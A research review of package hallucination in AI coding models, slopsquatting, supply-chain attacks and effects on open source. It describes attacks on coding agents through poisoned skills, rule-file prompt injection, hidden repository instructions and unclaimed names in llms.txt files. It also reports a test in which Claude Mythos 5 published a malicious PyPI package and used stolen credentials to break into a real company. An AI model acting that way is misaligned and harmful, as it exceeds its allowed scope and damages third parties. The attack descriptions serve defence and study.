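Different models mostly invented different package names. Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from just one model each, even though the test included several models from the same families.

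### Newer models and corrected figures

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The first versions of the paper, from May, reported that 4.62 to 6.10% of package mentions were invented and that all five models had invented the same 127 names. A November revision replaced those figures with 3.63 to 5.02% and 104 names.

The earlier versions relied on package lists from 2025, so they counted some newer packages as missing. They also counted some correct import lines as errors, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, programmers install `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`. The revised version checked the live registries to see whether each package had existed when the model wrote its answer. These and smaller corrections lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

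| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of package mentions that are invented but the lowest share of answers that contain an invented package. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

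Churilov concludes that the newer models invent package names about as often as the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is loose, however, because Churilov took names from the import lines and install commands in the code, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for lists of packages. This difference seems to have affected the results. In the older study, 15 of the 16 models invented Python packages at a higher rate on Stack Overflow questions than on prompts written by a language model, while all five models in Churilov's study had a lower rate on the Stack Overflow questions. Many of those questions need no package, so asking for one anyway may have raised the older figures.

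The finding about open models is better supported. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, invents packages at a rate within the range of the commercial models. Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average hallucination rate of 24.7% across eight models in Python, and nearly half of the packages named by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did not exist. Counting Python's built-in modules as invented packages, another easy mistake in this kind of test, would have raised the average to 32.3%.

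All five models in Churilov's study invented some of the same package names. These shared names make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. Churilov suggests that the models learned them from the same tutorials, which sometimes call a package by the name of a module inside it. For example, `@ember/service` is a correct import in an application built with the Ember framework, but Ember supplies it within its main package, so there is no separate package of that name to install.

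### How the request changes the rate

The prompts in both studies come from the same collection. Half are popular Stack Overflow questions, chosen to cover 240 topics. For the other half, the researchers took the descriptions of thousands of widely downloaded packages and had Llama 2 turn each into a request. One such request is for code that uses "the Fuzzy Self-Tuning PSO algorithm" to optimise a function. The collection covers a very wide range of programming, but it gives obscure requests the same weight as routine ones, which real users make far more often. The rates therefore don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter an invented package. The collection has also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on it.

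Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, show that the rate depends heavily on the request. They gave six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, which mostly call for mainstream libraries, and none of the 1,134 answers imported a package that did not exist. They then wrote 100 prompts that named niche or made-up libraries, such as a request to use "the deeplog package" to find anomalies in logs. Of the 600 answers to these prompts, 244 imported a nonexistent package. Calculated from their figures, the share was 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

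One of the six, an old model called CodeLlama-7B, invented no packages on the BigCodeBench tasks. In the test by Spracklen and colleagues, 26% of the Python packages it named did not exist, the worst rate in the table. The results differ because the two tests used different prompts and counted invented packages differently.

Small changes to a prompt can also lead models to name libraries that do not exist. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2026), in the paper introducing *LibHalluBench*, tested seven models on the mistakes developers make and the phrasing they use. When a prompt misspelled a library's name by one character, models used nonexistent libraries or functions in up to 26% of tasks. They accepted made-up library names in up to 99%, and requests that referred to time, such as asking for a recent library, led to errors in up to 84%. These are the worst results, not typical ones.

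Accepting a user's false package name is a different failure from inventing one. The model follows the user's words, as it should in most requests, and cannot check the name from memory. Requests for recent libraries test invention more directly, because the user supplies no name and the model's training data may include few libraries that fit.

### Languages and model size

*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) found that how often models invent packages depends on the model, its size, the programming language and how specific the request is. The paper reports the share of prompts that led to an invented package, so its rates are not comparable with figures for the share of package names that were invented.

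Studies differ on whether models invent package names more often for JavaScript or Python. In the 2024 study, JavaScript had the higher average rate (21.3%, against 15.8% for Python), but all five models Churilov tested did worse on Python. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's, which are less consistent. The two studies also collected names differently, which could have reversed the order.

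*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports that 22.2% of references to crates, Rust's packages, were invalid. The rates for six models, including GPT-5, ranged from 16% to 27%. But 45% of the invalid references were to modules in Rust's standard library, which nobody needs to install. Without those, about 12% of all references would be invalid.

Even that figure may be too high. The script treated any name before a double colon as a possible crate. A correct program can import `std::thread` on one line and call `thread::spawn` on another, and the script may have counted the second line as an invented crate called `thread`. That was the most frequent error in the study. Other names on the list, such as `trefcell` and `thashset`, look like the standard types `RefCell` and `HashSet` with a stray `t` in front, perhaps from a misread tab.

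A Go package's name is usually a web address, so a model has to reproduce the code's host as well as its name. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the GitHub addresses that models gave for Go packages were invented.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. Among the three DeepSeek models that Spracklen and colleagues tested, the smallest did best in Python and worst in JavaScript. In Churilov's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Sonnet 4.6. Zheng and colleagues found almost no difference between Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters (20.4% and 20.1%). But if the script caused many of those errors, it would have added a similar number to each model's count, which could hide a real effect of size.

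### Agents that can search

None of these tests let the models look anything up. An agent can search the web or query a registry, and an install command for a missing package fails, which gives the agent a reason to try another name. But the install fails only while the name is unregistered, and attackers exploit this by registering such names themselves.

TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, compared models with coding agents on 100 tasks. Most answers contained no invented package names. Invented names appeared mainly when a complicated request combined several new libraries, and models sometimes invented two to four of them. Agents that reasoned and searched the web invented about half as many, but they still invented one or two on the same difficult tasks.

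A search tool helps only if the agent uses it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested whether Cursor's command-line agent, running Gemini 3 Flash, gave the correct address for one GitHub repository. When the user told the April 2026 version to clone the repository, it searched in 95% of runs and gave a wrong address in 5.6%. When the user asked it to print the command for cloning the repository, it searched in only 10% of runs and gave a wrong address in 90%. The model and tools were the same, but the agent apparently answered the second request from memory in most runs. These figures are rough because they come from one repository and about 20 runs per wording, but the difference is too large to be chance.

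A system can also search for information and add it to the prompt before the model answers. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, this lowered the average package hallucination rate from 24.7% to 11.5%.

### Real packages that are the wrong ones

A package can exist and still be the wrong one. Its name may suggest the job the user wants done while its code does something else, or it may be unaffiliated with the intended project. Krishna and colleagues give an example of the second case.

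Hillah and colleagues found a similar problem by accident. One of their prompts asked for clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, with a library called `pyzenith`. All six models imported it. A package of that name had been on PyPI since December 2025, but its description calls it a framework for optimising machine-learning models. The researchers do not suggest that anything is wrong with the package, but it is not clear that it does clustering. The models' training data also predates it, so they could only guess at its functions.

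Most tests would count a real but wrong package as a success because they check only whether the name exists. Some invented names also belong to real packages in a different registry. Of the 76,489 distinct Python names that models invented in the 2024 study, 8.7% were real npm packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) also counts names that do not fit the language's ecosystem as hallucinations, but a package from the right registry that does the wrong job would still pass.

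To count the cases where a model names a real package but the wrong one, someone would have to determine what each package does and whether the model meant it. No study appears to have done this on a large scale, so it is unknown how far the overall rate of wrong packages exceeds the rate of nonexistent ones. An agent may also take longer to notice this kind of error because the installation succeeds. The first sign of trouble is a missing function, which the agent may mistake for a change between versions.

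### The link with popularity

Several results fit the idea that models invent names when they know little about a subject. Spracklen and colleagues found that prompts about topics and packages popular in 2023 produced more invented names than prompts about older ones, which they attribute partly to the models' training cut-offs. But the same prompts also produced higher rates in all five models Churilov tested, which came out in 2025 or 2026 and had had time to learn about those packages. For these models, having less text about the newer packages is a better explanation than having none, although the two sets of prompts may differ in other ways.

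Random sampling explains only some of the errors. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, models that always chose the most likely next token still invented 19.3% of their Python packages, compared with 24.7% under normal settings. So for many invented names, each token is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Deleted packages explain even fewer of the errors, since only 133 of the invented Python names in the 2024 study belonged to packages that had once existed.

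Spracklen and colleagues also found that models which named fewer distinct packages, mostly well-known ones, invented packages less often. They suggest that models should keep to a smaller list. Part of this correlation may arise because each new invented name adds to the number of distinct names. It could also be that better models both know more packages and choose more cautiously.

The link between these results and training-data frequency is still an inference, because no study here compared how often each real package appeared in a model's training data with how often the model got its name wrong. Jain and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They found that models make more mistakes with rare cloud functions, but they did not test package names. The blending explanation is based on how the finished names look, and Spracklen and colleagues leave the underlying cause open.

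If the inference is right, the habit of choosing familiar libraries protects users from invented ones. An assistant that always chooses pandas will at least name a package that exists. Asking for something newer or more specialised may get the user a better tool, but it also increases the risk of an invented one. Hillah and colleagues' count of invented packages rose from none in 1,134 answers to 244 in 600 for such requests.

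## Attacks that exploit models' choice of packages

Installing a package usually means running a stranger's code, often on a machine that also holds passwords and access keys. An attacker who can influence which package a model names can therefore reach many machines without contacting their owners. The attacker can register a package name that models invent, or publish a malicious package and promote it so that models choose it. Attackers can also take over a package that many projects already use, which does more damage if models recommend the same few packages to everyone.

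### Names that models invent

Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for registering package names that models invent, according to Hillah and colleagues. The word is modelled on "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspellings of popular package names. The attack is easy to mount because, as Churilov points out, anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. One registration could reach users of several companies' models, since those models invent some of the same names. npm rejects new names too similar to existing ones, according to Durnas in *What is Slopsquatting?*, but this does not stop an invented name that resembles no real package.

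In the best-known case, Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso found that models kept suggesting the package name `huggingface-cli` and, as a demonstration, published a harmless package under it in January 2024. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Durnas adds that Alibaba had put the wrong install command in the instructions for one of its public repositories. Some of the downloads may therefore have come from people following those instructions. Other people may have guessed the name from the real command.

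The name `react-codeshift` spread by accident. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces it to a change on 17 October 2025 that added 47 AI-written skills to one GitHub repository. Skills are files of instructions that agents follow for a particular kind of task, and at least two of the 47 included instructions to run the nonexistent package. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories.

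All 237 were copies of one error. About 100 repositories had the file in its original place, one user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project.

Eriksen's package had about 74 downloads on its first day and between one and four on each of the next five. New npm packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day from mirrors (copies of the registry) and security scanners, then none. Eriksen therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills, which is plausible, though the counts don't show who downloaded the package. The package was empty and harmed nobody. Some retellings exaggerate the case. 張 (2026) writes in *幽靈依賴*, a Chinese-language news article, that all 237 repositories downloaded the package automatically, but Eriksen found only that they mentioned it.

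The closest example of a criminal attack is `unused-imports`, a malicious npm package whose name is a shortened form of the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Durnas considers it a possible slopsquatting attack but acknowledges that nobody can prove why the attackers chose the name. It could also have targeted people, who shorten package names too. In May 2026, CSO Online (2026) still described attacks that use names invented by agents as "on the horizon".

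### Unclaimed names in documentation

An agent can also find an unclaimed package name in a document it reads. People put such names in documents without any help from AI. The documentation for MikroORM, a database library, included instructions to run a package that did not exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen reports discovering this by trying the instructions.

Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports a larger demonstration by researchers at an Israeli startup. They scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, big technology companies and Fortune 500 companies for `llms.txt` and `llms-full.txt`, files that describe a website for AI systems. They found 8,265 of these files, and 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

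The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that contacted their server when they ran. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed. The packages also reported which programs had started each installation, including Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. This is much stronger evidence than a download count, because it shows that the code ran and that agents were involved.

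The 120 files are not a count of AI errors. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists invented names, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and human error as possible causes. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) quotes an interview in which Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says that "agents treat vendor docs as ground truth". A correct instruction can also become dangerous if the company that wrote it abandons a name it uses and someone else claims that name.

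It is unclear how many agents read llms.txt files. The files are common, and Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of them. But webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) cites studies of web traffic in which programs rarely requested them. The article adds that an attack needs only one agent that reads the file while working on a task. Ars Technica reports that at least one site was sending visitors to live malware, so criminals may already be exploiting the problem.

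An unclaimed package name also led to a break-in at a real company during a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a made-up company that named a package that did not exist on PyPI. According to the prompt, the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One was a security company's malware scanner. The model took credentials from it and used them to get into more of the company's systems.

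### Addresses that models guess

*Beware of Agentic Botnets*, published in July 2026, demonstrated HalluSquatting with GitHub repositories and agent skills rather than packages. A repository's address includes its owner's account name, but people often ask an agent for a project without naming the owner. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking for the command to copy a project to the user's machine.

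The models gave a wrong address in 0.9% of answers about five famous projects created between 2013 and 2018, and in 92.4% of answers about ten projects from 2025 that were trending on GitHub. In 27% of the answers about the newer projects, the account in the address did not exist, so an attacker could have registered it. Projects like these are attractive targets because many people ask for them, but the models had probably seen little or nothing about them in training.

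The researchers then registered an account name that models often guessed and hosted a repository with hidden instructions there. They ran six coding assistants 20 times in each test. The assistants fetched this repository instead of the real one in 7 to 20 of the runs, and carried out the hidden instructions in 20 to 65% of all runs. The project suited the attack because five of the six models usually guessed the same wrong owner. These rates show that the attack can work, but the researchers ran all the assistants themselves, so the results are not evidence that anyone has used it.

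An assistant that searches the web first usually avoids the error, as the same study's test of Cursor showed. The rates don't apply to most packages on PyPI and npm, because their names usually don't include an owner, but Go packages are more exposed. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar risk with website addresses that models invent.

### Downloads and confirmed victims

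Download counts are weak evidence of victims. A registry counts requests for a file, and the count doesn't show who made them, why, or whether they ran the file. One machine can also be counted many times. If a company's automated tests reinstalled a package 100 times a day, they would add 9,000 downloads in three months, almost a third of the total for `huggingface-cli`.

Even a count of machines that ran a package's code can overstate how many people chose to use it. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems in the Mythos 5 incident belonged to security companies examining new packages, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. If so, nobody installed the package to use it, although the owner of one system still suffered a break-in.

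The `unused-imports` package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. npm has put it under a security hold, which replaces a malicious package with a placeholder. If the hold was already in place by then, those downloads did no harm.

No first-hand report appears to identify anyone who lost data or money because a criminal registered a package name that a model had invented. Such victims could exist without knowing it, because they would have to discover the theft, trace it to a package and remember that a model had suggested it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached about its test incidents had not noticed the break-ins.

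### Malicious packages promoted to models

PromptMink is a criminal campaign that uses real packages with deceptive descriptions. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Pezo, of the security company ReversingLabs, counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

The campaign uses two layers of packages. The bait packages do useful jobs for cryptocurrency programs and contain no malicious code, but they depend on other packages that steal credentials. When npm removed one of the malicious packages, the attackers published the same code under a new name and made the bait depend on that instead. The bait could therefore keep building a reputation.

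Pezo suspects that AI agents were the real targets, because the attackers published so many packages and boasted in the descriptions about how well each one works. The evidence that the packages fooled agents comes from two cases. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post, wrote that one of the bait packages had a function it needed. In February, a change that lists Claude Opus as co-author added the same package to a developer's cryptocurrency trading agent. The credit shows that Claude worked on the change, but not whether Claude or the developer chose the package.

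Pezo also writes that the packages deceived coding agents more successfully than people, but gives no comparison to support this. Rizzo describes methods that would work on both agents and people in *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network*. Rizzo's employer, the security company Panther, found over 50 malicious packages from PromptMink and two related families of malware in more than 100 GitHub repositories. Many of the repositories had search keywords packed into their descriptions or star counts inflated by bots. Accounts on X and Reddit recommended some of them, though Rizzo could not tell whether the attackers controlled those accounts. Neither report gives an amount for any money stolen.

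An attacker can influence an agent more directly by writing instructions that it will read. Researchers have demonstrated several versions of this:

- In *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), a malicious skill steers the agent to a package of the attacker's choice.
- *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) uses skills that look innocent but make the agent more likely to invent package names.
- In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, the attacker changes only a project's setup instructions, so that the agent installs a package from the wrong source or under the wrong name. The project itself contains no malicious code for a reviewer to find.

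These attacks require access to something the agent reads, whereas slopsquatting requires only a registry account. Agents also don't always follow the malicious instructions. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) added malicious text to the file where a project keeps its standing instructions for agents. Some agents refused to follow it, and one objected that `numpy_hl`, a name that imitates NumPy, "is not a legitimate package".

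### One popular package in many projects

Choosing only familiar packages avoids most invented names and obscure malicious packages, but it means depending on the same code as everyone else. Criminals have repeatedly taken over packages that people had good reason to trust. The malicious versions of axios published on 31 March 2026 may have reached even developers who had never chosen axios. ppb1701 warns in *Do Not Blow Your Cover* that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during a period of about three hours that day may have received one.

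According to Socket, malicious code in the September 2025 Shai-Hulud attack on npm searched each machine for npm and GitHub credentials. An attacker with stolen npm credentials can publish malicious versions of the victim's packages.

On 28 August 2026, an attacker published ten malicious versions of a package with 671,000 downloads a month. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* traces this to a mistake in the project's GitHub Actions setup that let outsiders start a release. Coding agents chose GitHub Actions almost every time in Amplifying's trials. If they also tended to make the same mistake when setting it up, many projects would share the weakness, but no study appears to have checked whether they do.

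None of these takeovers depended on a model's choice of package, and nobody seems to have measured whether models' defaults have made such attacks more damaging. If every library were equally likely to be taken over, concentrating projects on one library would make attacks on them rarer but much larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each library has a 1% chance of being taken over in a given year. If 1,000 projects all use one library, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are affected. If they are spread evenly over ten libraries, there is a 9.6% chance of at least one takeover (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but it would usually affect only 100 projects. The expected number of affected projects is ten in both cases.

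This assumes that all libraries are equally safe, but a popular one may be safer for each project that uses it. More people watch it, so someone is likely to notice a malicious release sooner. The axios compromise lasted about three hours. By contrast, one of PromptMink's malicious packages stayed on npm for 12 days after ReversingLabs first detected it. Its replacement appeared the same day, and the attackers were still updating the replacement more than five months later.

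Twelve days is about 90 times as long as the axios window. A project that installs a package at a random moment would be safer with a popular package that has the shorter window, unless attackers took it over about 90 times as often. Attackers do have more reason to target popular packages, since success brings more victims. These are also only two cases, and the PromptMink package was malicious from the start rather than taken over. Popularity isn't the only reason for a quick response. PyPI's automatic checks removed Mythos 5's package about an hour after it was published, although it had no established users.

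Agents that write their own code avoid this shared dependency. But if a model writes the same flaw into many projects, no maintainer can fix them all with one new release.

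## Effects on open-source projects and the choice of tools

If models favour a tool and developers publish the resulting code, later models may learn from that code and favour the tool even more. Gu and colleagues see their results as a sign of this loop, though they don't think AI alone is driving adoption.

### A toy model of the loop

This toy model uses invented numbers and has only two tools, A and B, which do the same job. People choose A 60% of the time, and models write half of all new code. If A makes up a share s of the code a model learned from, the model picks A with probability

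f(s) = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

This is sharpening with an exponent of 2. A's share of the new code is then

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × f(s)

and the next model learns only from that new code. At the start s is 0.6, so the first model picks A 0.36 / 0.52 = 69% of the time, and A's share of new code rises to about 65%. It reaches 68% in the next round and eventually settles at 75%. At that point models pick A 90% of the time and people still pick it 60% of the time, which averages 75%.

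The table shows where A's share settles under other assumptions.

| Share of new code that models write | No sharpening (exponent 1) | Exponent 2 | Exponent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 64% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 75% | 60% | 89% | 90% |

Without sharpening, models copy the existing proportions and A stays at 60%, so learning from each other's output doesn't by itself give a tool a growing lead.

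The loop can do more harm to a new tool. Suppose 60% of people prefer a new tool, but it makes up only 10% of the code the first model learned from. With an exponent of 2, if models write half of new code, the tool's share still climbs to 75%, but more slowly. If models write three-quarters of new code, its share gets stuck at about 19%.

The age of the training code also matters. Suppose that old code uses A 60% of the time, but people starting projects now choose it only 40% of the time, and models again write half of new code with an exponent of 2. If old code gets three-quarters of the weight in training, A stays ahead with about 53% of new code. If new code gets three-quarters, A settles at about 40%. If models train only on new code, A falls to 25%, because the sharpening now favours B.

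Nobody knows the right values for real libraries. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found signs of coding agents in about 72% of new projects and 26% of older ones, but a project counts even if an agent wrote very little of it. Daniotti et al. (2026) estimate that AI wrote 29% of Python functions by US developers at the end of 2024, before coding agents became common. Any loop probably works mainly through new projects, since Twist and Zhang's count suggests that agents add few dependencies to existing ones. The toy model also leaves out custom code and assumes that people's own preferences never change.

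### Concentration among Python packages

GitHub Copilot began as a tool that completes code while a programmer types. It fully supported Python but not R, another language for data analysis. *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) uses this difference to estimate Copilot's effect on packages. In October 2021, access to Copilot widened from fewer than 5,000 people to about 100,000. Batikas compared how the use of 1,351 packages that exist for both languages changed in each.

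Python projects' dependencies became slightly more concentrated relative to R's. One way to measure this is the effective number of packages:

exp(−Σ p log p)

where p is each package's share of all dependencies. Two packages with equal shares count as 2, but two with a 90–10 split count as only about 1.4. The effective number fell by about 28 from 961, or 3%. Among the quarter of packages that other software already depended on most, each gained an extra 0.22 dependents a month on average. The gain across all packages was not statistically significant.

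Downloads rose by about 10% and forks (copies of a project that people make to work on) by about 3%. People's interest, as measured by stars, forks and contributors, became no more concentrated. Batikas concludes that Copilot encouraged people to try more packages but to build on the same few.

Something other than Copilot's expansion could have changed Python relative to R, such as the growth of machine learning, which relies heavily on Python. Two checks make this less likely. Batikas found no such effect when assuming that Copilot had expanded a year earlier, and found a similar effect when comparing Rust with Haskell. The packages in the study are also unusual because they exist for two languages.

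When models similar to Copilot's completed real import lines, they suggested packages from the most depended-on quarter 2.33 times as often. This alone doesn't show bias, because a widely used package is more often the right completion. A more telling result is that the models' suggestions predicted which packages gained dependents, while frequency in the training data did not. The lack of a frequency effect counts against the simplest version of the feedback loop, in which publishing more code with a tool makes the next model favour it. However, the frequency counts may not match the data Copilot's own model was trained on.

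Batikas regards the 3% as a lower bound for today's agents, because an agent can add a dependency without a person deciding to. The figure could also be too high, because recent agents favour some younger tools and often write their own code, which people had little reason to expect from Copilot in 2021.

Library use was already very uneven before assistants became common. In Python posts on Stack Overflow, 0.4% of libraries account for half of all imports, according to *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024). Highly concentrated use is therefore not evidence of AI's influence unless the concentration has changed.

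### Developers who try more tools

Other studies find that people who use AI work with a wider range of tools. Daniotti et al. tracked US developers over time and found that an increase in the AI-written share of their code from zero to 29% was associated with 2.7% more new combinations of libraries. The result changed little when they counted only the 5,000 most common libraries, so obscure packages don't explain it. Nearly all of the increase was among experienced developers. It is unclear whether AI use led to the new combinations, since developers may turn to AI because a new project needs unfamiliar libraries.

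This result doesn't contradict Batikas's, because individual developers can try more libraries while the group's choices become more uniform. Suppose ten developers each use one library that nobody else uses, and an assistant then persuades all ten to add NumPy. Every developer now uses twice as many libraries, but NumPy accounts for half of all use, and the effective number of libraries has fallen from ten to about six.

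The change is much larger for programming languages. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub. In the month when developers first used Claude Code, the number of languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About two-thirds of the increase remained when the researchers excluded every change that credited Claude as co-author. They warn that some developers may have adopted Claude Code because they were starting a project in an unfamiliar language. Both researchers have ties to GitHub, which sells coding assistants.

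Their explanation is that an agent makes it easier to start using an unfamiliar language. A Python programmer can deliver a Rust program without first learning Rust, but must still be able to say what the program should do and check that it works. By the same reasoning, an agent could make a little-known library easier to adopt, provided that the agent can use it well enough.

GitHub makes a similar argument about difficult languages, suggesting that people now write more shell scripts because AI handles the awkward syntax. It also describes a "convenience loop", in which developers return to whatever works smoothly with AI. GitHub credits this loop for TypeScript's rise, because TypeScript's declared types give a model clearer limits on what it can write. The loop would then depend on how easy a language is to use with AI rather than on how common it already is. But GitHub doesn't test this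 explanation, and TypeScript may also have gained because many web frameworks now use it in their starter projects.

### Fewer public questions

Developers ask far fewer questions in public than they used to. Stack Overflow received 112,934 new questions a month in 2022 and 986 in September 2026, a fall of 99%, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026). ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so it can't explain the 37% decline between 2017 and 2022.

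Comparing similar sites gives a better estimate of AI's effect. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites work by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that compared Stack Overflow with forums whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those forums within six months. No such comparison covers the much larger fall since then. Part of that fall may have been self-reinforcing, because people have less reason to ask questions on a site where fewer people answer.

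The decline in public answers could hurt new libraries most. Models can learn about an old library from years of these answers, but a library released in 2026 will have very few, so models will have to learn the same things from its documentation and source code.

### Lost visits and lost income

Tailwind CSS, a framework for styling web pages, shows how a project can gain users and still lose revenue. In January 2026 its creator, Adam Wathan, wrote that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company had just laid off three-quarters of its engineers. Wathan blamed AI and said the documentation was the only way people learned of Tailwind's paid products.

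If Wathan's two figures cover the same period, the 40% drop in visits explains only part of the 80% drop in income. Income per visit must also have fallen, to about a third of its earlier level (0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33). One likely reason is that the company sold website templates, which a model can now write on request. Free alternatives such as shadcn/ui may also have taken sales, and some of the people most interested in the templates had probably bought them already.

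Koren and colleagues show that Tailwind's npm downloads rose while questions about it on Stack Overflow fell. This fits the idea that people now use Tailwind through AI without visiting its website or forums. But questions fell across all of Stack Overflow, and downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a tool.

In September 2026 Tailwind's company joined Shopify, which makes software for online shops. Wathan (2026), in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, reports over 110 million installations a week and says the move gives the framework a stable home. Wathan also wanted to develop it as part of a real product. Nichols (2026), in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*, describes the deal as an acquisition. Tailwind's popularity did not fund it directly, but it had made the framework important to a company that could. A small library that no large company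 relies on is unlikely to find such a buyer.

It is hard to tell how many other projects have the same problem. In *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??*, a member of the Django forum worried that fewer visits would make the project less attractive to sponsors, but noted that its website has no direct analytics.

### A model of maintainers' incentives

Koren and colleagues built an economic model of what would happen if Tailwind's problem became widespread. In the model, developers first put resources into creating a package without knowing how good it will be. They then publish it only if the expected rewards, such as income or reputation, justify the work of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. Users choose a package and either use it directly or have an AI agent use it for them.

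Agents make new software easier to build, which encourages people to create packages, but they also keep users away from documentation and forums, where maintainers find customers and recognition. If a share v of users works through agents and only direct users bring maintainers any reward, the average reward per user falls to 1 − v times its earlier level.

The number of published packages then falls in the same proportion. With the researchers' preferred values, it falls by 70% when agents handle 70% of use. The total benefit to users, calculated from their formulas, falls by 36%, even though agents make each remaining package easier to use.

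The model also gives the lowest reward per user that would keep developers creating as many packages as before. As a fraction of the old reward, it is

(1 − v)^ω, where ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

Here β, the importance of existing software in making new software, is 1/3; θ, how readily users switch between direct use and agents, is 3; σ, how readily they switch between packages, is 1.5; and γ, which describes how evenly quality is spread among packages, is 3. These values make ω equal to 0.1. If v is 0.7, the lowest workable reward is 0.3^0.1, or 89% of the old one. Maintainers could therefore lose at most about 11% of their reward, but under these assumptions they lose 70%.

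The gap is large because package creation responds much more strongly to rewards than to easier coding. In the model, a 1% fall in the reward per user cuts the number of packages created by 1.25%, while a 1% gain in the productivity of existing software raises that number by 0.375%.

These results depend heavily on where maintainers' rewards come from. Many maintainers work on open source as part of a salaried job, and Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly as employees' time. If half of all rewards did not depend on how people use a package, the loss would be 35% instead of 70%, which is still above the 11% the model allows. Keeping the loss to 11% would require about 84% of rewards to be independent of usage.

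The cost of publishing and maintaining a package could change the result more. The model holds this cost fixed, but agents can also write documentation, fix faults and prepare releases, which could lower it. The number of published packages in the model depends on the reward per user divided by this cost, so if both fell by 70%, the number would not change. The value for σ is also uncertain because it comes from a study of video games.

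The number of published packages has so far increased. Malo and colleagues report that new packages on PyPI grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT, 1% a year from December 2022 to January 2025, and 23% a year after that. Over the same periods, growth in new Rust packages went from 39% to 19% and then to 123%. These figures don't refute a prediction about the long run, and spam or changes in registry rules may have added to the recent ones. Many new packages may also have no users and no one who intends to maintain them.

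*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) examined 13,360 AI chat sessions in 1,356 open-source projects and found that projects generally gained contributors after adopting AI, though growing projects may be more likely to adopt it. Extra contributions also take up maintainers' time, and developers surveyed for the study worried about the burden on reviewers. Koren and colleagues report that about a fifth of the security reports sent in 2025 to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were worthless AI-generated text that volunteers still had to read.

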